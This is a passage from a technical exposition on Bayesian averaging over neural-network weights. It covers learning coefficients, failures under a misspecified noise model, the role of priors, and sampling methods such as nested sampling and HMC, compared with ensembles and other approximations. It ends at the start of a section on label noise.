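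$\lambda$ can be smaller, for example in a model that predicts the product $ab$ of its two weights. If the true value is zero, then $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$, and the good settings lie along both axes. Their area is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor, so $\lambda=1/2$, compared with $\lambda=1$ for a regular model with two weights.

The learning coefficient determines how quickly the Bayesian average learns. After $n$ examples, the settings that still fit well are roughly those with $K(w)<1/n$, and their prior probability is about $n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the log evidence therefore exceeds its ideal value by about $\lambda\log n$. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the expected loss on the next case is the expected increase in minus the log evidence when that case arrives. The excess is therefore about

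$$\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the same leading term. The result holds under some technical conditions, and the bound $\lambda\le d/2$ requires a prior that is positive at the optimal settings. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for expressing ignorance, is zero at the singularities and makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$. An unsuitable prior can therefore remove the advantage of averaging.

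For maximum likelihood and MAP, Murfet and colleagues give an error of $C/n$, where $C$ comes from the maximum of a random process and is generally greater than $\lambda$. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, says that in singular models the maximum-likelihood solution often diverges or generalises very badly.

Suppose a unit can respond to either of two uncorrelated features, neither of which affects the target, and that the features and the noise all have variance 1. Fitting feature $j$ to $n$ training cases gives a spurious weight $Z_j/\sqrt n$, where $Z_j$ is standard normal. This weight adds $Z_j^2/2n$ to the loss on new cases, but it also improves the log-likelihood of the training data by $Z_j^2/2$. Maximum likelihood therefore always chooses the feature with the larger $Z_j^2$, which is the one that adds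 more loss on new cases.

The larger of two such squares averages $1+2/\pi\approx1.64$, so $C\approx0.82$. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the average's error is about 39% lower. With a fixed Gaussian prior that treats both features alike, MAP has the same leading error as maximum likelihood. Adding more irrelevant features would raise $C$ but leave $\lambda$ at 0.5.

If one feature did matter, enough data would identify it and the difference in leading error would disappear. Heavy noise or a small dataset delays this. The example gives some theoretical support to the claim that networks benefit from averaging when data are scarce and noisy, although real networks are much harder to analyse.

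Murfet and colleagues tested the prediction on small teacher-student networks with three inputs and three outputs. They drew each teacher at random and trained a student of the same form to a MAP solution. They then froze the student's early layers and sampled only the weights in the last layer or in the last two layers, which have 18 weights in total. If the error is proportional to $1/n$, the constant of proportionality measures how much data a method needs to reach a given error.

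| Student network | MAP | Last layer sampled | Last two layers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 early hidden layer, linear end | 10.71 | 6.41 | 9.71 |
| 5 early hidden layers, linear end | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 1 early hidden layer, ReLU end | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 early hidden layers, ReLU end | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Sampling two layers reduced the constant by 9% to 58%. Sampling just one layer did better in the first network, although it is further from full marginalisation. Murfet and colleagues suggest the singular geometry of two layers may have made sampling difficult. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior did far worse than MAP in every case, so the advantage of averaging depends on how one computes the average.

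The same study estimated $\lambda$ for a network with 21 weights and five hidden units. The estimates lay between 0.52 and 0.56, about a twentieth of the 10.5 for a regular model of that size. If correct, they would mean that the network has only about one effective weight, even when its true function uses all five units. But the estimates come from sampling, and they could be too low if the exploration was incomplete.

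There are two larger obstacles to applying the theory to scarce data. First, the theory describes what happens as $n$ grows, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that its arguments do not directly cover models with far more weights than examples. Second, the comparison with $C/n$ assumes that training reaches the maximum-likelihood or MAP solution. Gradient descent may stop elsewhere, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. The $\lambda/n$ result is a good reason to test averaging on networks, but it doesn't give the size of the gain at 200 examples.

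### How a wrong noise model can make the average overfit

So far we have assumed that the likelihood is correct. When the model is misspecified, no weight setting describes the process that produced the data. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the posterior then generally concentrates around the setting with the smallest divergence from that process. More data reduce the influence of a poor prior, but they generally do not correct a wrong likelihood.

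Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how much damage a plausible mistake can do. In their main experiment, a fair coin decides the type of each data point. Half the points are "easy", with every input and the target equal to zero. For the other half, the inputs are Gaussian and the target is

$$y=0.1\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)+\text{noise of variance }1/20.$$

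The fitted linear models have up to 50 inputs, with a prior that favours fewer. They include the true relation between inputs and target, and are wrong only in using the same noise variance everywhere. The true variance is zero at the easy points and 1/20 elsewhere, and the best single variance is the mean of the two, 1/40.

When Grünwald and van Ommen included exact, noise-free points in the data, the posterior put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 examples, the average's squared error was about three times that of the best model, and its estimate of that error was too low. When they made the noise level the same for every point, the same method did very well. Allowing 100 inputs made the failure persist for more examples, but only when the noise model was wrong.

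The failure arises because differences between the predictions of different weight settings can look like uneven noise. Models with many inputs and a small noise variance all predict nearly zero at the easy points, so their averaged forecast is narrow there. At other points their predictions differ, so the averaged forecast is wide. No single model in the set can produce a forecast whose width varies in this way.

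An invented example shows why this is worthwhile in log loss. If the forecast's variance at the easy points falls from 1/40 to 1/160, its log loss there improves by $\tfrac12\log4\approx0.69$. At the other points, where the variance is still 1/40, an added squared error of $m^2$ adds $20m^2$ to the log loss. The added error can therefore reach $m^2\approx0.035$ without a net increase in log loss, although the overall squared error then rises from 0.025 to 0.042.

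The average's log loss remained good, and for roughly the first 100 examples it was even better than that of the best single model in the set. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayesian averaging is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. In a version of the example with polynomials and 100 data points, the average overfitted less than the single best fit, found by maximum likelihood, but did worse than methods that made more allowance for the wrong noise model.

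### Learning a temperature

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to weaken the likelihood with an exponent $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(w\mid D)\propto p(D\mid w)^\eta\,p(w).$$

Setting $\eta=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller value makes it broader, which amounts to a temperature $1/\eta$ above 1. (The cold posteriors that later work found useful in image classification go the other way.) Their method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by predicting the training points in sequence. For each candidate value, it fits the posterior to the first $i-1$ points and scores point $i$, then selects

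$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{w\sim p_\eta(w\mid D_{<i})}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big].$$

This score takes the logarithm for each sampled setting before averaging. The plotted score in the XOR experiment did the same, which hid the benefit of combining predictions. That order is useful here because differences between the settings' predictions can no longer improve the score by resembling the noise. When Grünwald and van Ommen averaged before taking the logarithm, the procedure chose an $\eta$ close to 1 and did not fix the problem.

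SafeBayes chose $\eta\approx0.4$ in the polynomial example, which removed most of the overfitting. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points as it did with a correct model, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging. In a related test, a simpler method, leave-one-out cross-validation, predicted each point from all the others. It chose a good $\eta$ when the score was squared error but failed badly when it was log loss.

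These experiments show that a wrong noise model can make averaging fail, but not how often this happens. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that the question needs study on real data.

Changing the temperature is also only a partial fix, because it changes how much the data count, but with plenty of data the posterior still gathers around the same setting. Jewson explains that a few outliers can move that setting a long way, because log loss grows without bound as the probability of an observation approaches zero. Statisticians often respond with a noise distribution that has heavier tails than the Gaussian, such as Student's t, or with a loss that limits the influence of any one point. When the form of the errors is known, changing the likelihood addresses the cause more directly than changing the temperature.

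### The posterior is not always the best weighting

Misspecification also undermines the proof that the Bayesian average is optimal, because new targets are no longer distributed as that average predicts. Averaging the same networks in different proportions may then give better predictions. In *Learning under Model Misspecification*, Masegosa (2019) argues that it usually will when some combination of networks can predict better than the best single network.

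A Bayesian average can predict worse after seeing data than before, as in a two-coin model that Grünwald and van Ommen discuss. One coin has a 0.2 probability of heads and the other 0.8, but the real probability is 0.6. The prior weights the coins equally, so the first forecast is 0.5, with an expected log loss of 0.693. As tosses accumulate, almost all the weight moves to the 0.8 coin, the closer of the two, and the expected loss rises to 0.778. Fixed weights of one third on the 0.2 coin and two thirds on the 0.8 coin would give a forecast of 0.6 and a loss of 0.673.

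Masegosa traces the problem to what the posterior optimises. Write $\rho$ for any weighting of the settings, $\hat L(w)$ for the mean log loss of setting $w$ on the training data and $\pi$ for the prior. The Bayesian posterior is the $\rho$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E_\rho[\hat L(w)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)}{n}.$$

The first term is the typical loss of one sampled setting, and nothing in the expression favors settings that make different mistakes. As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks and the weight concentrates on the best individual setting. This does no harm if the model is correct, because that setting is the true one, but if the model is wrong, it removes the benefit of combining settings.

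Masegosa's alternative starts from a tighter form of Jensen's inequality. If $L(w)$ is the expected log loss of a setting on new cases, the loss of the combined prediction is at most

$$\mathbb E_\rho[L(w)]-V(\rho),$$

where $V(\rho)$ measures how much the settings disagree about the probability of what happened. Subtracting an estimate of $V(\rho)$ from the training objective produces a weighting that favours diversity.

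The correction can be small. In the two-coin example with unlimited data, minimising this bound puts 99% of the weight on the 0.8 coin, although the best share is 67%. Masegosa also derives a tighter bound, which generally did better in experiments on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new objectives mostly had lower test log loss than a standard approximation to the posterior, but on CIFAR-10 classification no single-Gaussian approximation beat the MAP solution. The networks had only 20 hidden units, and the comparison did not include an accurately computed posterior, so these results are stronger evidence for the new objectives than against exact averaging.

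SafeBayes penalises disagreement so that the posterior concentrates around the best single model. Masegosa's method works against that concentration, which Masegosa regards as the cause of the lost performance. SafeBayes is meant to recover good squared error and an accurate estimate of it, while Masegosa's method aims for the lowest log loss from the combined models. Anyone testing a repair for misspecification therefore has to choose first which score to judge it by.

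### Why a poor prior matters most when data are few

The log posterior is the sum of $n$ log-likelihood terms, one per example, and a single log-prior term, up to a constant. The prior may therefore determine the result when there are ten examples, but it usually has little effect when there are ten thousand. An exception is a prior that gives the right region of weights zero probability, because the posterior probability there stays zero however much data is added.

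When data are scarce, a single fit with a good prior can predict better than averaging with a flat prior. In the linear teacher-student calculation with noise variance 1 and two examples per weight, averaging under a flat prior has an excess log loss of 0.347, while a single MAP fit under the correct prior has 0.207. At 1.1 examples per weight, the figures are 1.20 and 0.296. At 100, the difference has almost disappeared.

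Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar effect when their noise model was correct. In a regression with 50 inputs, the true coefficients had a variance about 1,000 times smaller than the prior implied. Ordinary Bayesian averaging did much worse than SafeBayes, which used a smaller $\eta$ that strengthened the prior's pull towards zero. They add that such wide priors are not unusual, because people often choose them to avoid ruling anything out.

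For networks, Wilson and Izmailov want a prior that allows a wide range of functions but concentrates its probability on the kinds that suit the problem. If a prior spreads its probability too evenly, it includes the true function, but learning it takes many examples. For images, they favour convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, over networks that connect every input to every unit. The choice of architecture is therefore part of the prior, and in a small-data comparison the single fit benefits from it too.

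Choosing a prior by its evidence is tempting, since this needs no held-out data. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, explain why it can mislead. The evidence is a product of successive predictions,

$$p(D)=\prod_{i=1}^n p(D_i\mid D_{<i}),$$

so it includes the poor early predictions that a broad prior makes before it has seen much data. Such a prior can have low evidence and still lead to a posterior that predicts well. The opposite can also happen, with a prior that explains the training set better but learns less from it. Lotfi and colleagues propose leaving out the early terms and scoring only the later predictions, each conditioned on the data before it.

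Misspecification is a further difficulty. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression with 50 inputs, choosing the strength of the prior by the evidence gave the best results of all when the noise model was correct but failed badly when it was wrong.

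## Computing the average

The proof that no other method beats the Bayesian average applies to the exact integral, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Experiments test approximations to it, so a disappointing result may come from the approximation rather than from averaging. Some approximation methods take hours on a network of 150 weights, while others need little more computation than ordinary training.

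Most methods replace the integral with a sum over $S$ weight settings:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),\qquad w_s\sim p(w\mid D).$$

The main difficulty is usually finding the plausible weight settings and drawing them in the right proportions, rather than drawing enough of them. Suppose we draw settings from the prior and weight each by its likelihood. If the settings that fit the data make up only a fraction $e^{-20}$ of the prior probability, finding one would take about 500 million draws on average. Once we can draw plausible settings independently and in the right proportions, a modest number can be enough. If the sampled networks' probabilities for a class have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 independent samples has a standard error of 0.02, however many weights the network has.

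### Nested sampling

Nested sampling closes in on the good settings in stages. Imagine sorting all weight settings by likelihood, and let $L(X)$ be the lowest likelihood among the best-fitting share $X$ of the prior. The evidence, an integral over every weight, then becomes an integral over one number:

$$p(D)=\int_0^1L(X)\,dX.$$

For the coin with three heads and a uniform prior, the best-fitting share $X$ runs from $\theta=1-X$ to $\theta=1$. So $L(X)=(1-X)^3$, and the integral is 1/4, as before. For a network nobody knows the function $L(X)$, and the algorithm estimates it as follows:

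1. Draw $N$ settings from the prior, known as live points, and compute the likelihood of each.
2. Remove the live point with the lowest likelihood, $L_i$, and record it.
3. Replace it with a new draw from the prior whose likelihood is above $L_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the live points can add almost nothing to the evidence.

The algorithm never measures the remaining share $X_i$ directly, but its average behaviour is known. The shares that correspond to the $N$ live points are spread uniformly between 0 and the current share, and the largest of $N$ such numbers averages $N/(N+1)$ of the maximum. Each removal therefore shrinks the share by a factor of about $e^{-1/N}$, so $X_i\approx e^{-i/N}$. The evidence and the posterior weight of each recorded setting are

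$$Z\approx\sum_iL_i\,(X_{i-1}-X_i),\qquad p_i=\frac{L_i\,(X_{i-1}-X_i)}{Z}.$$

The averaged prediction is the sum of the recorded networks' predictions, each multiplied by its $p_i$. With $N=1{,}000$ live points, reaching a share of $e^{-20}$ takes about 20,000 removals. The logarithm of each shrinkage factor has a standard deviation of about $1/N$, so the accumulated error in the log evidence is roughly $\sqrt{20{,}000}/1{,}000\approx0.14$. *CERIDWEN* (2026), a program that fits models of stars to the light of galaxies, stops once the live points hold less than 0.7% of the evidence.

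Nested sampling handles separate modes well because the live points start spread across the prior. As the likelihood threshold rises, the permitted region can split into islands, each holding a share of the live points in proportion to its volume. Adding up the evidence within each island gives the mode weights $Z_k$ used in the XOR experiment. Yallup and colleagues ran that experiment with PolyChord, a nested sampling program that keeps track of the islands, using 1,000 live points and 10,000 initial draws from the prior. They called a mode prominent if its evidence was more than a thousandth of the largest mode's, which is roughly enough to supply one of 1,000 posterior samples.

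The sampler can still miss a narrow mode. If the region around the mode holds 0.1% of the remaining volume when it separates from the rest, the chance that none of 1,000 live points lies in it is $0.999^{1000}\approx37\%$. With 5,000 live points, the chance falls below 1%.

Step 3 takes most of the effort. Martino and Llorente (2026), in *Nested Sampling*, argue that drawing from the restricted prior can be harder than sampling the posterior directly. If we redraw from the whole prior until a point qualifies, each draw succeeds only with probability $X_i$. PolyChord starts at a surviving live point, picks a random direction, finds how far the permitted region extends along that line and jumps to a random point within that stretch. It repeats this many times, because after a few jumps the new point is still close to the starting point. The *Compromise-free* study used five repeats per parameter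 and checked that the results did not depend on that number. Its longest runs, on networks with up to 156 weights, took up to 12 hours.

Estimates of the practical limit on the number of parameters differ. Yallup and colleagues put it at about 1,000. *SunBURST* (2026), which presents a competing method, states that the computation grows with the number of modes times the square of the number of parameters, and becomes prohibitive beyond 50 to 100 parameters. Duplicate modes add to the difficulty, since even ten tanh units give about 3.7 billion copies of each solution. A sampler can safely miss duplicates, but without a constrained prior it is hard to tell whether the sampler has also missed a solution that makes different predictions.

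Graphics processors (GPUs) have made nested sampling much faster. In *Nested Slice Sampling*, Yallup, Kroupa and Handley (2026) remove many live points at once and generate the replacements in parallel. Their program ran more than ten times as fast as older ones on the same hardware, and fitted a 103-parameter model of stock-market volatility in 79 seconds. They recommend replacing about a tenth of the live points at a time and never more than half, because the evidence estimate gets much worse beyond that. They expect that problems with more than 1,000 parameters may need methods that use gradients, and consider the practical limits an open question. Yallup has since used samplers that estimate the evidence on networks with 528 to 1,280 weights.

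### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC does use gradients, which lets it work with far more weights. It explores the surface

$$U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w),$$

whose low points are the peaks of the posterior. One can picture the current weight setting as a ball on this surface. HMC gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while without friction and records where it ends up. One iteration has these steps:

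1. Draw a momentum $r$, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Follow the motion for a fixed number of leapfrog steps of size $\varepsilon$. Each leapfrog step updates the momentum, then the weights, then the momentum again:

$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

3. Compute the energy $H=U(w)+\tfrac12|r|^2$ at the start and at the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1,e^{H_{\text{start}}-H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise record the old weights again.

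Exact motion would keep $H$ constant, so HMC would accept every move. Leapfrog steps introduce small errors, and the acceptance test removes the bias they would cause. If $H$ rises by 0.5, for example, HMC accepts the move with probability $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$. The evidence cancels from the difference in energy, so HMC can run without computing it, but HMC also gives no estimate of it.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) show in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* how much computation this takes for a modern network. They used 512 of Google's specialised processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They chose a trajectory length of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior, because that length gives independent samples from a round Gaussian. With $\alpha^2=1/5$ and a step size of 0.00001,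 each sample needed 70,248 leapfrog steps, and every step required a pass through the whole training set. Three chains of 290 iterations therefore needed about 61 million passes. Larger steps would have required fewer passes, but in a short test a step size 50 times larger reduced the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

HMC gives separate modes the right weights only if its chains move between them often enough. In one dimension, a ball at the bottom of a mode can cross a barrier of height 2 if its momentum towards the barrier exceeds 2, which happens in 2.3% of iterations. A barrier of height 20 needs a momentum above 6.3, which happens in about one in eight billion iterations. Running more chains from different starting points can find more modes, but if the chains cannot cross between them, the starting points determine how many samples come from each mode.

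It is unclear how often chains get stuck in large networks. Papamarkou and colleagues saw it happen on XOR in a network with only nine weights. Izmailov and colleagues, however, found that one long chain predicted almost as well as two or three chains with the same total computation. They infer that their network's posterior has large connected regions that contain many different functions, so a chain can find varied predictions without jumping between isolated modes.

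Nested sampling has become easier to use as an alternative for small models. *PolyStan* (Fowlie, 2025) connects the nested sampler PolyChord to Stan, a widely used statistics program that normally relies on HMC.

### Faster samplers for larger networks

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that reduces computation by starting each chain from a trained network. The chain moves at constant speed, and the gradient and some added noise change only its direction.

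These chains skip the acceptance test. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues argue that the test forces HMC to take ever smaller steps as the number of weights grows, whereas a modest reduction in step size is enough to make the error from skipping it negligible compared with the other errors. Without the test, the chains do not sample exactly from the posterior, but the program adjusts the step size to keep the energy errors small.

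Each chain uses 120,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 1.1 million for chains based on NUTS, a version of HMC that tunes itself. On a dataset of protein measurements, sampling took 20 minutes instead of 153. On six small regression tasks, sampling took about one to four times as long as training the starting networks. The largest network, which classified film reviews, had 106,190 weights.

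The method weights every chain equally, so training still determines how much each mode contributes to the average. Its results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, show separately the gain from exploring around one solution and the gain from combining several.

| Prediction on Fashion-MNIST | Log loss, 7,452 weights | Log loss, 61,706 weights |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 0.725 | 0.361 |
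| One chain | 0.684 | 0.225 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.486 | 0.227 |
| All chains combined | 0.430 | 0.216 |

Most of the gain for the smaller network came from combining runs from different starting points, but for the larger network a single chain did as well as the whole deep ensemble. No general rule about how many modes a sampler must visit would fit both networks.

All the samplers described so far use the full training set at every step. Ordinary training uses small random batches, but doing the same in a gradient-based sampler adds noise to every gradient. If that noise is stronger for some weights than for others, the chain settles into the wrong distribution. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) rescale the weights to even out the noise. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, this reduced the squared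 bias from 0.50 to 0.055, while a sampler with exact gradients reached 0.0001.

Their sampler also undoes any step with an unusually large energy error, because otherwise the chains of large networks moved into regions of very low likelihood. With both changes, it handled an image classifier with 11 million weights, a language model of similar size and an image network with 22 million weights. On the largest, its log loss was 0.771, compared with 0.986 for a deep ensemble. They acknowledge that some approximation bias remains, as it does in other samplers that use batches. These are useful results about prediction, but at this scale there is no exact average to compare them with.

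### Methods that describe one solution

The Laplace approximation is the oldest shortcut, and MacKay used it in the early 1990s. After finding the MAP solution $\hat w$, one measures how sharply $U$ curves there. With $A$ as the matrix of second derivatives, the approximation is

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat w,A^{-1}).$$

It covers a single mode and requires one training run plus the calculation of $A$. For $d$ weights, $A$ has $d^2$ entries, or $10^{14}$ for ten million weights, so practitioners simplify $A$ or calculate it only for the last layer.

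The coin shows how such a Gaussian can lose the benefit of averaging. With three heads and the prior that favours fair coins, the posterior peaks at 4/5. The curvature there gives a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.18, which puts 13% of its mass on impossible values above 1. Its mean is 4/5, so the averaged forecast equals the MAP forecast, although the true average gives heads a probability of 5/7, or 0.71. If we keep the same model and data but fit the Gaussian to the coin's log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, the averaged forecast is about 0.69.

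Laplace approximations at several modes can be combined. Egéa and colleagues draw samples from such a combination for the seven-weight network with eight modes, then correct them by weighting or an acceptance test. This can recover the right proportions among the modes, but only if the search for modes has found every important one and the Gaussians overlap well with the posterior.

Variational inference chooses an approximating distribution $q$, usually a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent, by minimising

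$$\mathbb E_q[-\log p(D\mid w)]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w)).$$

Apart from a factor of $n$, this is the expression that the exact posterior minimizes when $q$ is unrestricted. The method needs only two numbers per weight and one training run, usually longer than normal. But if the posterior has two equal, well-separated modes, a $q$ that covers just one of them is only $\log2\approx0.69$ above the minimum. A single Gaussian stretched across both would usually do much worse because it would put mass in the gap between them.

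Treating weights as independent also makes $q$ too narrow. If two weights have a Gaussian posterior with correlation 0.95, the best independent approximation gives each weight a standard deviation $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx0.31$ times the correct one. It therefore understates the uncertainty in any prediction that depends on a poorly determined combination of the two.

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an average by leaving this switching on at prediction time, running the network many times and averaging the outputs. According to the *Compromise-free* study, dropout is popular partly because standard training software can handle it. The method needs one training run and many prediction runs, and all of its variants come from one trained solution. Their spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. If that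 rate is fixed, the random switching is the same whether the network was trained on 200 examples or 200,000, whereas the posterior would be narrower with the larger dataset.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues training with a fairly high learning rate after the network has reached a good solution. It records the weights during this phase and fits a Gaussian to them. This takes little more compute than one ordinary training run. This Gaussian, too, describes only one mode of the posterior, and its width depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the posterior's shape.

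### Do deep ensembles count as marginalisation?

A deep ensemble can reach several modes, but it needs one full training run for each member. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each member. It takes as long to train as a deep ensemble, but with 20 samples from each Gaussian, prediction takes 20 times as much compute. A version that needs less compute uses only the centre of each Gaussian. All three methods usually give every training run equal weight.

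Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average, although many researchers describe them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They point out that the aim is to compute an integral over predictions, and that drawing a representative set of posterior samples is only one way to do so. Once one sample is included, adding a network from another mode of the posterior may improve the estimate much more than adding a hundred samples with nearly identical predictions to the first.

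They tested this on a regression problem with one input, using 200 HMC chains as a near-exact reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came much closer to the reference than variational inference did, and it improved as they added members. Variational inference stayed overconfident between clusters of data however many samples they drew. On larger networks, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles matched HMC's predictions about as closely as a standard batch-based sampler did, and more closely than variational inference did. The ensembles' predictions still differed clearly from HMC's.

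Yallup and colleagues object that training need not reach modes in proportion to their posterior mass. The same objection applies to HMC chains that stay where they start, and possibly to the 200-chain reference.

An example shows how much the proportions can matter. Suppose the posterior has two modes, both roughly Gaussian. The peak of Mode B is twice as high, but Mode A is twice as wide in each of three directions and equally wide in the rest, so it has eight times the volume. The evidence ratio is then $8:2$, which gives Mode A a weight of 0.8 and Mode B a weight of 0.2. For a new input, the networks in Mode A give the positive class a probability of 0.8, and those in Mode B give it 0.1. If training is equally likely to reach either mode, the forecasts are as follows.

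| Forecast | Weight of Mode A | P(positive) | Expected log loss if the model is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 0 | 0.10 | 1.56 |
| Large ensemble, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Evidence weights | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The ensemble and the exact average would choose different classes, so the objection matters in practice. But the ensemble still removes about 90% of the MAP solution's excess loss. In this example, including the second mode reduces the loss far more than correcting its weight would.

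An ensemble approximates the Bayesian average less well if training rarely reaches an important mode. If only one run in ten ended in Mode A, an ensemble of five networks would miss it 59% of the time. More data can also widen the gap between the two averages. Wilson and Izmailov say that an ensemble, like the Bayesian average, collapses onto one explanation as data accumulate, but this happens only if training stops reaching the poorer modes. If each example favours Mode A over Mode B by 0.01 in log-likelihood, 1,000 examples multiply the relative evidence for Mode A by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. But if a fifth of training runs still end in Mode B, a large ensemble will give it a fifth of the weight.

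One could keep the ensemble and correct the weight given to each mode. Yallup and colleagues accept that a correctly weighted collection of single-mode fits would describe the posterior adequately. For large networks, however, the correction is hard to compute, because small errors in a mode's estimated width accumulate over all the network's weights. A 1% error in width in every direction changes the log evidence by about 0.09 for a network with nine weights, but by about 10 for one with 1,000. Unless similar errors cancel between modes, they would cause one mode to receive almost all the ensemble weight. Weighting the modes equally is also wrong, but it avoids this instability.

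As an ensemble gains members, its prediction converges to a mixture whose proportions depend on the training procedure, so adding members alone does not turn it into a posterior sampler. In a test of the claim, an ensemble's results belong in a separate column from those of the single fit and the sampled posterior.

### How a failed computation shows itself

The simplest warning is disagreement between chains that should be sampling the same posterior. The usual statistic is $\hat R$. For long chains, it is approximately

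$$\hat R\approx\sqrt{\frac{W+B}{W}},$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B$ is the variance of the chains' means. Suppose that two chains give a test case average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 within the chain. Then $W=0.0025$, $B=0.125$ and $\hat R\approx7$. If the averages were 0.55 and 0.57, $\hat R$ would be 1.04.

For a network, it makes more sense to calculate $\hat R$ from predictions than from weights, since two chains in duplicate modes have different weights but identical predictions. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Izmailov and colleagues, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, although it was very large for some weights. The chains had reached similar predictions for most test images without exploring the same weights.

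Results that keep changing as a run gets longer are another warning sign. Izmailov and colleagues discarded different numbers of early samples and looked for a trend in the performance of the rest. They found none on film reviews, but on CIFAR-10 performance rose slowly for about 50 iterations, so they discarded that many. With nested sampling, one can double the live points or the number of repeats and check whether the evidence changes by more than its stated error.

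Repeating the whole computation with new random numbers can expose larger failures. On a 97-parameter model of radon levels, Yallup, Kroupa and Handley obtained a log evidence of −2,591 with a spread of 2.4 over five runs. A competing sampler that moved by random steps clearly failed, giving −3,034 with a spread of 376.

Agreement between runs is a weaker check, because every run may miss the same mode. On a model of carbon dioxide records, the random-step sampler gave a log evidence of 880.8 with a spread of only 1.4, while nested sampling gave 874.4 with a spread of 2.4. The true value is unknown, but the two estimates of the evidence differ by a factor of about 600.

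Problems with known answers help to detect missed modes. On a ten-dimensional mixture of five Gaussians with a true log evidence of −46.05, nested sampling gave −45.97 and the random-step sampler −47.93. A network's symmetries provide a similar test with no extra computation. The seven-weight tanh network has eight modes that are symmetric copies of each other, so under a prior that treats them alike, each must have an eighth of the posterior mass. If a sampler gives one copy half of the mass, there is little reason to trust the share it gives to solutions that are not copies.

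### Separating averaging from its approximation

An experiment that compares an approximate average with a MAP fit measures the sum of two differences:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{approx}}-\text{loss}_{\text{MAP}}=(\text{loss}_{\text{approx}}-\text{loss}_{\text{exact}})+(\text{loss}_{\text{exact}}-\text{loss}_{\text{MAP}}).$$

The claim about marginalisation concerns only the last bracket. A poor result does not refute it, because the approximation's error may have cancelled or outweighed a real gain. In the coin example, averaging with a Gaussian fitted to $\theta$ would have shown no benefit, while fitting the Gaussian to the log-odds would have shown most of the gain. The Gaussian approximation that did worse than MAP in Murfet and colleagues' experiments may also have hidden a real gain, since sampling did better on the same networks.

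A good result from an approximation does not confirm the claim either, because an approximation can predict better than the exact average when the prior or likelihood is wrong. In the XOR example, extra weight on the second mode would have improved the test score. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles did better than HMC on corrupted images, so the ensembles' success there is little evidence for the exact posterior.

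Simulated data can help to tell these cases apart. One can draw weights from the prior, use the network with those weights to generate training and test data, and compare the approximate average with other methods over many draws. The exact average has the lowest possible expected log loss over these draws, so if another method does better than the approximation by more than chance would explain, the computation is at fault. If the approximation does well on simulated data but worse than other methods on real data, the most likely cause is the prior or the noise model, although the real data may also have produced posterior modes that the simulated data did not.

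## Telling the model about wrong labels

Averaging over weights gives little protection against a wrong label if the likelihood assumes the label is reliable. Suppose a quantity's true value is 0 and five measurements of it give −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10, where the last is a recording error. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the mean of the five, 2.02. Under a flat prior, the posterior has the same mean and a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the Bayesian average is just as wrong, and the posterior gives almost no probability to values near 0. A likelihood that allows for occasional large errors moves the estimate to about 0.1, with or without averaging.

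### Labels that flip at a known or unknown rate

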